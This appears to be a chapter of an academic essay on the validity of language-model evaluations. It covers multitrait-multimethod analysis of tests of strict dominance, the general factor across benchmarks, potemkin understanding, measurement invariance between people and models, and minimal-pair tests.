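Suppose a researcher wants to show that a set of tests measures understanding of strict dominance rather than general skill with payoff tables. The comparison concept could be the zero-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell. Recognising a zero-sum game requires adding the two players' payoffs within each cell, whereas recognising dominance requires comparing one player's payoffs between options.

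The researcher measures each concept in 60 models by three methods. In classification, the model labels a table as having the property or not. In generation, it produces a table that has the property. In probing, the researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the model's internal activations, and records the probe's accuracy. The numbers below are invented. D stands for dominance and Z for zero-sum.

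| | D, classify | Z, classify | D, generate | Z, generate | D, probe | Z, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, classify | (.90) | | | | | |
| Z, classify | .62 | (.88) | | | | |
| D, generate | .58 | .35 | (.80) | | | |
| Z, generate | .33 | .55 | .50 | (.82) | | |
| D, probe | .30 | .29 | .28 | .30 | (.70) | |
| Z, probe | .31 | .32 | .27 | .29 | .66 | (.75) |

Classification and generation scores correlate at .58 on dominance and .55 on zero-sum games, which meets the first criterion. Both correlations are well above the .33 and .35 for pairs that share neither concept nor method, which meets the second. Only the generation scores meet the third, because .58 and .55 are higher than the correlation between the two generation tests (.50) but lower than the correlation between the two classification tests (.62). A tendency to say "yes" on both classification tests could produce that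 higher correlation.

Correcting for unreliability raises the .58 to .68 and the .62 to .70. The classification test for dominance still fails, but only narrowly, and much of the original gap arose because the generation scores were noisier. With 60 models, a difference of .02 is well within sampling error. The researcher should lengthen the generation test before attributing the failure to the yes-or-no format.

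The probe scores meet a lenient version of the first criterion, since a correlation of about .25 is enough to rule out chance with 60 independent models. But the dominance probe correlates at about .30 with every test, including the zero-sum tests, so it fails the second criterion. It also fails the third badly, because the two probes correlate at .66. Somebody who saw only the .30 correlation between the probe and the classification test might report modest convergent evidence, even though the same model's zero-sum score predicts the probe's accuracy just as well.

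When a matrix shows no convergence, Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is a serious possibility for language models, because classifying tables and creating them may depend on different mechanisms. If so, "understands dominance" would have to be split into two claims.

The fourth criterion doesn't apply here because two concepts give only one correlation between concepts in each block, which leaves no pattern to compare. A third concept would provide a pattern and also strengthen the discriminant evidence. That evidence is never complete because, as Campbell and Fiske point out, a researcher can show only that a measure differs from the particular measures used for comparison.

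### When the test takers are models

The usual matrix compares people, but it can be adapted to compare models. The correlations would then show, for example, whether models that classify dominance well also generate good examples of it. But differences between models do not reveal how any one model reaches an answer, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about people.

A researcher can also correlate results across items within one model. Suppose a model is given 200 tables in which A fails to dominate B. In separate conversations, it correctly denies dominance for 160 of them and correctly names the spoiling move for 120. If the two successes were unrelated, both would occur on about 96 tables (.8 × .6 × 200). If both occur on 115, the correlation is about .48, which suggests that the two answers have something in common.

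The methods may agree only because some tables are large and hard to read. The comparison concept, zero-sum, helps test this. If the model's dominance and zero-sum answers are right or wrong together on the same tables as often as its dominance answers are across methods, the difficulty of the tables is the likelier explanation. This design suits claims about a single model, but it cannot include generation, where the model makes up its own tables.

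Both designs need variation in scores, because correlations can't be calculated when a single model gets every item right or when every model in a group scores 100%. Strong current models may well reach that level on small dominance problems. The researcher then has to write harder items or add weaker models, but adding weaker models makes differences in general ability affect the correlations more.

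Models are not independent of one another either. Many learned from similar web text, and many are modified copies of a few base models. Sixty models from six families therefore provide less evidence than sixty unrelated ones, and a quirk of one family's training can look like a relation between two abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make the published models an unrepresentative sample.

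The largest problem is that some models are better than others at nearly everything. Statisticians describe this with a general factor, an unobserved quantity that raises every score. A score's loading is its correlation with that factor. If the scores for two concepts each have a loading of .8 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, which is higher than the .57 that represented agreement between two methods in the made-up matrix.

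Loadings that high are realistic. Kearns describes an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which loadings averaged .81 across 591 models on a public leaderboard. So if two tests of dominance correlate at .70 across such models, most of that correlation may be unrelated to dominance. If both tests load .8 on the general factor, removing that factor reduces the correlation to (.70 − .64) / (1 − .64), or about .17.

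A general factor is hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical facts with verbal and pictorial items. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variation was general, about 21% came from the form of the items and about 11% from their content. The 61% might reflect real competence, such as experience in a workshop. It might also reflect features the verbal and pictorial items shared, including multiple-choice options and the same answer sheets. Campbell and Fiske thought that only more varied methods and more distinct traits could settle the question.

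### Fifty-six benchmarks

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to language models is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from mid-ranked ones, and four on which the models' formatting distorted the scores. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated how similarly the two benchmarks ranked the models. Because models in the same family are related, they resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty.

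One of the dropped benchmarks shows that method variance can have a crude source. The instructions required a one-word reply, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route, so a model that followed the instructions could not get them right. On those items, 47 models scored zero.

With summarisation excluded as an outlier, two capability benchmarks labelled with the same concept agreed no better on average than two with different labels. Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers, comparing a statistical model that gave each language model one ability for both benchmarks with another that gave it a separate ability for each. They scored how well each statistical model predicted the answers, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the score by .011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and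 by .016 for two reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were no more distinct from each other than the two reasoning benchmarks were.

Some benchmarks seemed to have the wrong label. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, with average correlations .15 higher. According to Desai and colleagues, companies that report a bias benchmark for a new model often report only this score.

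Some of the concepts could be separated. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and benchmarks for avoiding needless refusals correlated at −.42, so models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Researchers had built the second kind to catch a failure that the first would miss.

The evidence on method variance varies in quality. The best comes from bias benchmarks that score race and gender separately, which is close to a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark correlated far more highly than scores for the same concept from different benchmarks, with an average difference of .72.

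Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks that used different response formats. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (.275 against .138). When they coded format only by whether another language model marked the replies, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for concept fell to about zero. But language models marked all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the benchmarks marked by a language model were nearly the same set as the refusal benchmarks. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, behaved more like other multiple-choice tests, which fits the format explanation, but it is a single benchmark.

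Most cells of the matrix are empty because the study used existing benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not remove the general factor. Their labels are broad, so a weak correlation between two bias benchmarks could mean that bias has several parts rather than that either test is bad. Replies to multiple-choice questions had a limit of five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left most models no room to write out any reasoning. The sample did not include the newest and strongest models, but nearly all the main results held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

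### How much of the general factor is size?

The general factor is easier to study in a narrower set of data. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking now closed, has scores for 4,576 downloadable models on six benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) asked how many independent dimensions the six scores contain. They divided the variation into uncorrelated components, squared each component's share of the total, and took the reciprocal of the sum. Two equal components give 1 / (.5² + .5²) = 2, and one component with all the variation gives 1. On the leaderboard, the largest component had about 76% of the variation and the result was 1.7. Scores on two of the benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, correlated at .96.

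In a separate analysis, scores on the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, including biology and economics, had a dimensionality of 1.1. This means that models that know more biology also know more economics, even though the two are different subjects. Likewise, reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities even though Desai and colleagues could not separate them, but the scores are poor evidence for two abilities.

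The choice of models can reverse a correlation. Across all 4,576 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and on a reasoning benchmark called MuSR correlated at about +.50. In a selected group of 188, the correlation was −.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models do better on both benchmarks and this can hide a trade-off among more similar models. A matrix for language models therefore means little without a description of the models in it.

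Kearns tried to account for model size in an analysis of 4,395 of the leaderboard's models, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The ordinary analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved capabilities plus an error specific to the task. The error term accounts for quirks such as confusing wording, so that they don't distort the estimated capabilities. Kearns let each capability depend on the model's size, measured by the logarithm of its number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). Kearns also replaced the straight line relating capabilities to scores with an S-shaped curve that rises from the score expected from guessing to full marks.

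The ordinary version produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and were easier to interpret. The third, for example, was strongest on tasks that require tracking several steps, such as following objects as people swap them. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size.

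The results don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. So the curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved a standard index that trades off fit against complexity, but the simpler version fitted the data more closely on the absolute measures.

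A simpler calculation gives a better estimate of how much size contributes. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it fell to .48 after Kearns subtracted what size predicted for each task. Size is therefore part of the general factor but probably not most of it. The rest may include the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters doesn't measure. It may also include method variance, because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice tests from one collection. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the study measures many traits with only one method.

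Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, fitting the weights to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and predicting the highest 20%. The new method's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't allow for measurement error and 3.56 for size alone. The advantage over the rival was not statistically significant (p = .64), and the new method had lower error than the rival on only 12 of the 19 tasks. These data therefore do not establish that allowing for measurement error improves predictions, although it is sensible in principle.

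### Splitting a score into trait and method

*Coordinates of Capability* by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) proposes making the division between trait and method explicit. Its central equation is

observed difference = trait + method + random error

Sakhawat and colleagues define nine measures of how far a model's replies shift when the test method changes, but they report no new data. They treat each reply as a point in a space, such as a political map with an economic and a social axis. The tester rewords the question, translates it or gives the model a persona, and measures how far the point moves. For rewording, the measure is the average distance of the replies from their centre. The centre is used to estimate the trait, and the scatter around it to estimate the effect of the method.

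The equation is a useful reminder, but a tester cannot split one score into three unknown parts. That requires measuring several traits with the same set of methods, as in the original matrix. Sakhawat and colleagues lay out such a grid, crossing alignment (closeness to a chosen reference point), pluralism (covering opposing views) and robustness with direct questions, rewordings, translations and personas. But they give no formula for several cells, such as the effect of translation on pluralism.

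Averaging over rewordings also removes only the errors that change with the wording. A model that judges dominance by adding up payoffs will give the same verdict however the tester phrases the question. It will be perfectly stable by this measure, but the scheme will count the shortcut entirely as part of the trait.

Sakhawat and colleagues restrict their framework to subjects where small changes in wording make small changes in meaning, and explicitly exclude formal logic, arithmetic and computer code. This rules out strict dominance, where changing one payoff from 1 to 3 can turn a "yes" into a "no". The framework is better suited to studying a model's political opinions than its understanding of game theory.

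### From broad benchmarks to single concepts

The results on method variance probably apply at least as strongly to tests of single concepts. A benchmark with a thousand varied questions can average out some of the quirks of each question, though often not enough of them. A test of a single concept, such as strict dominance, may use the same template throughout, so one badly worded instruction or a marking program that rejects two-word answers can affect every item.

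The results on discrimination carry over less well. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge rank models similarly, but each benchmark mixes many skills, and a reasoning question often requires knowledge. Dominance and zero-sum games may still be separable because both have exact definitions, so a researcher can write items on which the right answers differ, such as a zero-sum table in which no option dominates. The researcher can also fill every cell of the matrix by testing the same concepts with every method, which isn't possible with existing benchmarks.

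The general factor will remain if researchers compare large models with small ones. One way to avoid this is to take copies of one model and train some on dominance, some on zero-sum games, some on both and some on neither, using only yes-or-no questions. The copies would all have the same size and starting weights. If training on dominance improved the classification, generation and probe scores for dominance but did not change the zero-sum scores, that would be convergent and discriminant evidence that general ability could not easily explain.

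The training could still teach a shortcut, such as comparing totals, that works for both classification and generation, so the final tests would need tables on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The experiment would also mainly validate the tests. To find out whether the original model understood dominance, the researcher would still have to give it those tests before the extra training.

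## Exam questions written for people

Many of the questions researchers give language models come from exams written for people, such as the SAT, medical exams and the Advanced Placement tests that American pupils take for university credit. Such an exam may have only two or three questions on a concept, yet teachers trust the results to judge which students understand it. Whether researchers can trust the same questions to test models depends on why the questions work for people.

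### Why a few questions can be enough

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that short exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which leads to predictable mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the pattern is 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual misunderstandings can write questions that expose them.

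Suppose that students who misunderstand strict dominance all compare totals, best cases or worst cases. They will all wrongly say yes if asked whether A dominates B when A pays 5 in the first state and 2 in the second, while B pays 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A student who answers this one question correctly therefore understands dominance, unless they guessed.

That reasoning fails if a model can misunderstand dominance in a way that no student does. A model that used only the right-hand payoffs would also answer correctly, because 2 is less than 3, and so would a model that answered "no" for every unfamiliar table.

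### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues put the argument into symbols. X is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which assigns 1 to the strings it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings S ⊆ X such that

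if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who is right about everything in S must be right about the whole concept. "Minimal" means that S contains no more strings than necessary. If students make only the mistakes listed above, the table with 5 or 2 against 1 or 3 is a keystone by itself.

F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have. A model has potemkin understanding if its f agrees with f* on every string in a keystone but differs from f* on some other string. Each string where they differ is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, which were façades. The model that uses only right-hand payoffs passes the keystone but wrongly classifies A as dominating B when A pays 1 or 5 and B pays 3 or 2, so that table is a potemkin.

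Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h. They also make the stronger claim that human benchmarks are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This doesn't follow, because it would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h. A model that made only some of the human mistakes would still fail the exam whenever it misunderstood the concept.

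Even that is more than the test needs. A model that looked only at the left-hand payoffs would make a mistake no student makes, but it would still fail, since it would answer "yes" to the keystone because 5 is more than 1. The test requires only that no wrong interpretation in F_l agrees with f* on all of S. A test writer can work towards this by adding tables that catch more kinds of mistake. This is harder for models than for students, because examiners have long experience of students' mistakes and nobody has a comparable list for models.

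The definition is also very strict, because a single wrong verdict anywhere in X makes f different from f*. People make occasional mistakes, so taken literally, the definition would imply that hardly anybody understands anything. It makes more sense to treat f as the rule someone follows and occasional mistakes as noise.

### Can one function describe an incoherent model?

Suppose a model writes a poem as an example of a haiku and then, in a new conversation, denies that the poem is a haiku. If f(x) is the model's answer to a fixed yes-or-no question about x, then f(poem) is 0 and there is no contradiction. But this f leaves out the examples the model writes. If f has to cover both what the model offers as valid and what it accepts as valid, the poem gets both 1 and 0, so f is not a function.

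This matters because Mancoridis and colleagues use model-written definitions as keystones. To draw a claim about f from a good definition, they have to assume that models write and judge by the same interpretation.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by describing one model with two probabilities. The generator, p_G(y | x), is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x. The validator, p_V(v = 1 | x, y), is the probability that the model judges y to be valid when given a different prompt. The model is consistent with a set of beliefs if its validator accepts exactly the responses in that set and its generator writes only those. The two probabilities can describe a model that recognises dominance but can't construct an example of it.

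Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) make a simpler change in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, where they treat the model as a function from prompts to responses. Conflicting verdicts are then answers to different prompts. Either change describes models more accurately, but "the model's interpretation of dominance" may no longer refer to any one thing. A claim that a model understands dominance would then have to specify the prompts for which this is true.

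### Defining a concept and using it

The main experiment covered 32 concepts, of which 12 were literary techniques, 9 came from game theory (including strict dominance) and 11 were psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept. They marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They then looked at how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly:

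- In classification, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists as the right answer.
- In generation, the model wrote an example that also had to meet extra constraints, such as a poem with a particular word in it.
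- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

The failure rates were .55 for classification and .40 for both generation and editing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third. When asked to complete a verse whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

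The rates aren't on the same scale. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent chance. The models therefore got about 27% of these questions wrong, not 55%. Classification looks like their worst task, although they gave a larger share of wrong answers on the other two.

It is tempting to halve all three figures, which would bring generation and editing down to 20%, but that would be a mistake. The paper's tables describe only the classification values as doubled, and the numbers bear this out. Each model wrote one example for each of the nine game-theory concepts, and GPT-4o's failure rate there was .78, which is seven ninths. Halving it would mean that GPT-4o got three and a half examples wrong. So the models really did fail 40% of the generation and editing tasks. (The conference version,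 by Mancoridis and colleagues, prints an overall classification rate of .44, but the rates it lists for the seven models average .55.)

### Would people have done better?

A failure rate of 40% means little without knowing how people would do, and the experiment had no human participants. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that, by definition, anyone who answers a keystone correctly must be able to use the concept. But that assumes that definitions are keystones for people, which is what a human comparison would test. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and *CORE* (2025) found a similar pattern in models, which could usually still recite the definition of the concept behind a mathematics exercise they had failed.

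Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before believing the student understands it. They therefore simulated larger keystones, made up of the definition and up to four correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from .19 with the definition alone to .40 with four classifications added, which they call a modest gain.

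Ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard, though, since a model that gets 91% of independent questions right will manage it only about 39% of the time. The simulation shows that five correct answers don't guarantee near-perfect use of a concept, and they probably don't for people either.

The generation rate also averages over very different results. Across the seven models, the mean failure rate was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases. Two models failed every game-theory task. The constraints in the game-theory tasks may explain much of this. For Pareto optimality (an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse), the model had to produce a three-by-three table with an exact number of such outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. A person who understood the concept might need several attempts on paper. Messick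 would have called this irrelevant difficulty, because a model that understood the concept could still fail by losing track of the constraints.

I would not dismiss the experiment on these grounds, and neither should a sceptic: 

the models also got about 21% of the game-theory classification questions wrong, and those had no extra constraints to lose track of. The classification errors on biases, about 35%, are weaker evidence, because reasonable people can disagree about whether the author of a Reddit post is catastrophizing.

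Even the 94.2% may overstate the models' understanding, because a model that can write a good definition may still fail to notice a bad one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed or changed parts of definitions and asked models whether the results were correct. All the models accepted 69 of the falsified definitions. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 supplied the missing words in its reasoning and then approved the definition without them. That looks more like charitable reading than ignorance, and a busy expert might do the same.

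### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that misuses a concept may be following a wrong but consistent rule, or it may have no consistent rule at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time (reported as .22, because the rate is doubled so that 1 means chance). GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, less than 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more than half the time.

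A model can be consistent and still misunderstand a concept. If it wrongly judges dominance by totals, it will write a table in which A has the larger total, then confirm that A dominates. DeepSeek-R1 was inconsistent on only 2% of its own examples, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, and no other model failed more.

Disagreement doesn't always show confusion either, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them. GPT-4o was right to deny that "out" rhymes with "soft", so it knew enough about rhyme to catch the mistake, though not enough to prevent it.

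### Is .62 a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human markers. A model answers a question from the multiple-choice benchmark Massive Multitask Language Understanding. If it gets the question right, it writes five more on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers in separate queries, and every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was .62, which Mancoridis and colleagues describe as a lower bound.

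They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either error would show misunderstanding. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher than the measured one.

However, the .62 is also doubled. The models gave an unexpected grade 31% of the time, and changing the scale doesn't raise that lower bound on mistakes to 62%.

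Nor does every mistake show that the model misunderstands the concept. In the paper's own illustration, a Claude model considers two people, one of whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It answers that they are third cousins, which is right, and then marks the answer wrong. It may not understand what a third cousin is, or it may have miscounted the generations. Several other things could also produce an unexpected grade:

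- The prompt tells the grader to accept an answer only if the reasoning is completely correct, so it may reject a right answer because of one careless step.
- The model may overlook an error that it was told to make subtle.
- It may fail to add a real error, so that a grade of "correct" is accurate.
- The question it wrote may be ambiguous, or may depend on some other concept.

A single correct multiple-choice answer is also a poor keystone, since a guesser would get one question in four right. If every question had a definite answer, the procedure does show that at least 31% of the trials involved a mistake in answering, in adding the error or in grading. That helps in judging how far to trust models that check their own work, but it isn't a lower bound on misunderstanding.

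The two self-grading tests don't support each other either, so they provide no convergent evidence by Campbell and Fiske's first criterion. Across the nine models, the rates of self-contradiction and the supposed lower bounds correlate at about −.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relation, but two measures of the same misunderstanding should agree better than that.

### Newer models

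Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on the models of 2026, so we can infer little about those models from its failure rates. In the closest study, Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were consistent with their own output on 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own version.

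Their scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged .89 when they had written a valid example of a concept and .67 when they had written an invalid one. GPT-5.2 scored .86 and .69. On the 2025 study's scale, where 0 is perfect, the averages correspond to .11 and .33, so newer models still contradict themselves. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different concepts and the newer one let each model name the concept behind each question.

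Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after allowing for scores on a medical exam. But how consistently a model used a particular concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept (p = .66), so the result rests on differences between just ten models. Some models may answer yes to almost anything, which could explain the link because it would raise their consistency without making their medical answers more accurate. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

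The gap between recognising and producing also persists in some newer models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared judging whether an answer was acceptable with listing the acceptable answers. On one set of problems, GPT-5.1 scored .26 higher at judging than at listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored .08 higher. Both had a large gap on computer code. The models' extended reasoning was turned off, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary use. Gaps also vary with the test, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found for reasoning about other people's minds.

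### Does a score mean the same thing in people and models?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they gave a test designed for one group of people to another. A test has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

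F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the response, ξ is the attribute, y is a level of that attribute, g is the group and F is the distribution of responses. Once we know a test taker's level of the attribute, knowing their group should not help us predict their response. A student and a model that understand dominance equally well should be equally likely to get any question right. This condition fails if the model saw the question in training or if a table loses its columns when pasted into the prompt.

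The same exam mark can be weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a class understands dominance, and that 95% of those students pass an exam, along with 5% of the rest. A student who passes then has a 95% chance of understanding dominance. Now suppose that half of a group of models understand it and 95% of those pass, but shortcuts allow 60% of the others to pass too. A model that passes then has only a 61% chance of understanding dominance (.95 / (.95 + .60)).

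Sühr and colleagues argue that psychologists build and calibrate a test for a particular population, so its scores have no established meaning outside that population. They compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their worked example is a personality test. They model the response to each item as

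X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a baseline, ε is error and λ, the loading, indicates how strongly the response depends on the attribute. A weaker form of invariance requires only that the loadings match. For the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% of the variation for the people and about 6% for GPT-4.

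This comparison is weak. The human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random differences between runs of one model. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to them. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but report that other ways of creating variation did not produce invariance either.

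Many personality tests include reversed items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises a score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that picks the same option every time will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as the average person does. This means a model's profile may look human only because its answers don't depend on the questions.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four models a survey about whether shoppers find Amazon's product recommendations useful and easy to use, and report that the answers generally met the usual standards of validity, although Llama 2 fell short on convergent evidence. But they started each survey with a random answer and had the model choose every later answer based on the earlier ones. A model that is good at continuing a consistent character would produce the expected correlations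 even if it did not find the recommendations useful.

Evidence from tests of ability bears more directly on claims about understanding. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), roughly the same human exam questions are often hard for models and people, but how closely the two difficulty rankings match varies widely between subjects and tests. Invariance can fail among models, too. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that about 32% of the questions it tested from Massive Multitask Language Understanding were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English, relative to the other questions. In Swahili the figure was 69%. If a test measures different things in English and Swahili, researchers can't assume that it measures the same thing in students and models.

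### Keeping the ordinary meaning of the words

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop constructs and tests specifically for AI. One objection is that people who ask whether a model understands dominance are using "understands" in its ordinary sense. Even if researchers define a new attribute that only models have and measure it perfectly, they will have answered a different question. Freiesleben argued similarly for starting with human theories of reasoning.

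Sühr and colleagues consider defining "machine intelligence" as the amount of computing used in training, but reject this as misleading because people already have clear expectations of the word "intelligence". They argue that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a human counterpart should show that the scores relate to other things as the human trait does. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, suggests a compromise in which a human construct is redefined for models so that it keeps its role in the theory but allows for a different mechanism.

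A test designed for AI still needs validating. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a questionnaire for language models and found that the models' self-reports did not match their behavior.

How far researchers should depart from human tests depends on the construct. Psychologists derived the main dimensions of personality from differences between people, so there is little reason to expect the same dimensions in models. But f* for strict dominance is the same for people and models. Researchers can therefore keep the concept and change only the questions, to catch models' mistakes as well as students'.

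Researchers could check whether an exam detects shortcuts by training copies of a model to judge dominance by totals, by the right-hand column or by remembered verdicts, then giving each copy the exam. If any copy passes, the exam needs another question to rule out that shortcut.

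## Changing the wording or the rules of a task

An exam question that rules out the known shortcuts may still be answerable by others. Testers can partly address this by altering the question and comparing the answers. Someone who understands strict dominance should give the same answer when only the wording changes, a different answer when a decisive payoff changes, and the right answer under a new rule once they know it.

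### Three ways to alter a dominance question

In the usual example, A yields 3 if the rival plays left and 1 if the rival plays right, while B yields 2 and 0, so A strictly dominates B.

An invariance test changes a detail of the task that shouldn't affect the answer. The tester might call the options "the coast road" and "the mountain road", reverse their order, or write "profit" instead of "payoff".

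A minimal-pair test alters a task as little as possible while changing the correct answer. For example, if B's payoff of 0 becomes 2, B does better than A when the rival plays right, so neither option dominates.

A counterfactual task changes a rule that people normally take for granted. Suppose the tester keeps the four original numbers but says they are losses. Smaller numbers are now better, so B strictly dominates A.

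| Version | Right answer | Model recalls the textbook verdict | Model goes by totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A dominates | A | A |
| Options renamed | A dominates | A, if it recognises the table | A |
| B's 0 becomes 2 | Neither | A | Neither (4 each) |
| B's 0 becomes 1.5 | Neither | A | A (4 against 3.5) |
| Payoffs are losses | B dominates | A | B (smaller total loss) |

A model that adds up payoffs gets four of these five right. Raising B's 0 to 2 makes the totals equal, so the model correctly stops favouring A, but for the wrong reason. Raising it to 1.5 instead exposes the mistake. The rule change doesn't expose it, because a model that adds up payoffs and treats losses as bad will pick the smaller total. Success on a counterfactual task is therefore good evidence against recall, but weak evidence against a shortcut that works under both rules.

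### Scoring versions together

If the tester gives a point only when the model gets both members of a minimal pair right, a model that guesses yes or no at random scores 25% on average (.5 × .5), instead of the 50% it would get if each item were scored separately. A model that always says "yes" scores zero, because the two members have opposite answers. That model would still pass every invariance test, so stable answers are weak evidence of understanding unless the model also changes its answer when it should.

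Pair scores are lower than ordinary scores even for a good model. If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are random, it gets 81% of pairs right, so the nine-point difference does not by itself show a failure to understand.

The pattern of errors can be informative, though. A model that gets 75% of items right could get anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs right. If it gets every original right but only half the altered versions, it will get 50% of pairs right, which suggests that it isn't responding to the change. If it gets 75% of pairs right, it must be getting both versions of some tables wrong and both versions of the rest right, which suggests that some tables are just hard to read.

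### Word overlap in inference tests

A well-known early use of such tests was in natural language inference, where a model reads a sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. They used templates to write 30,000 items, and this shortcut would give the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every important word in "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

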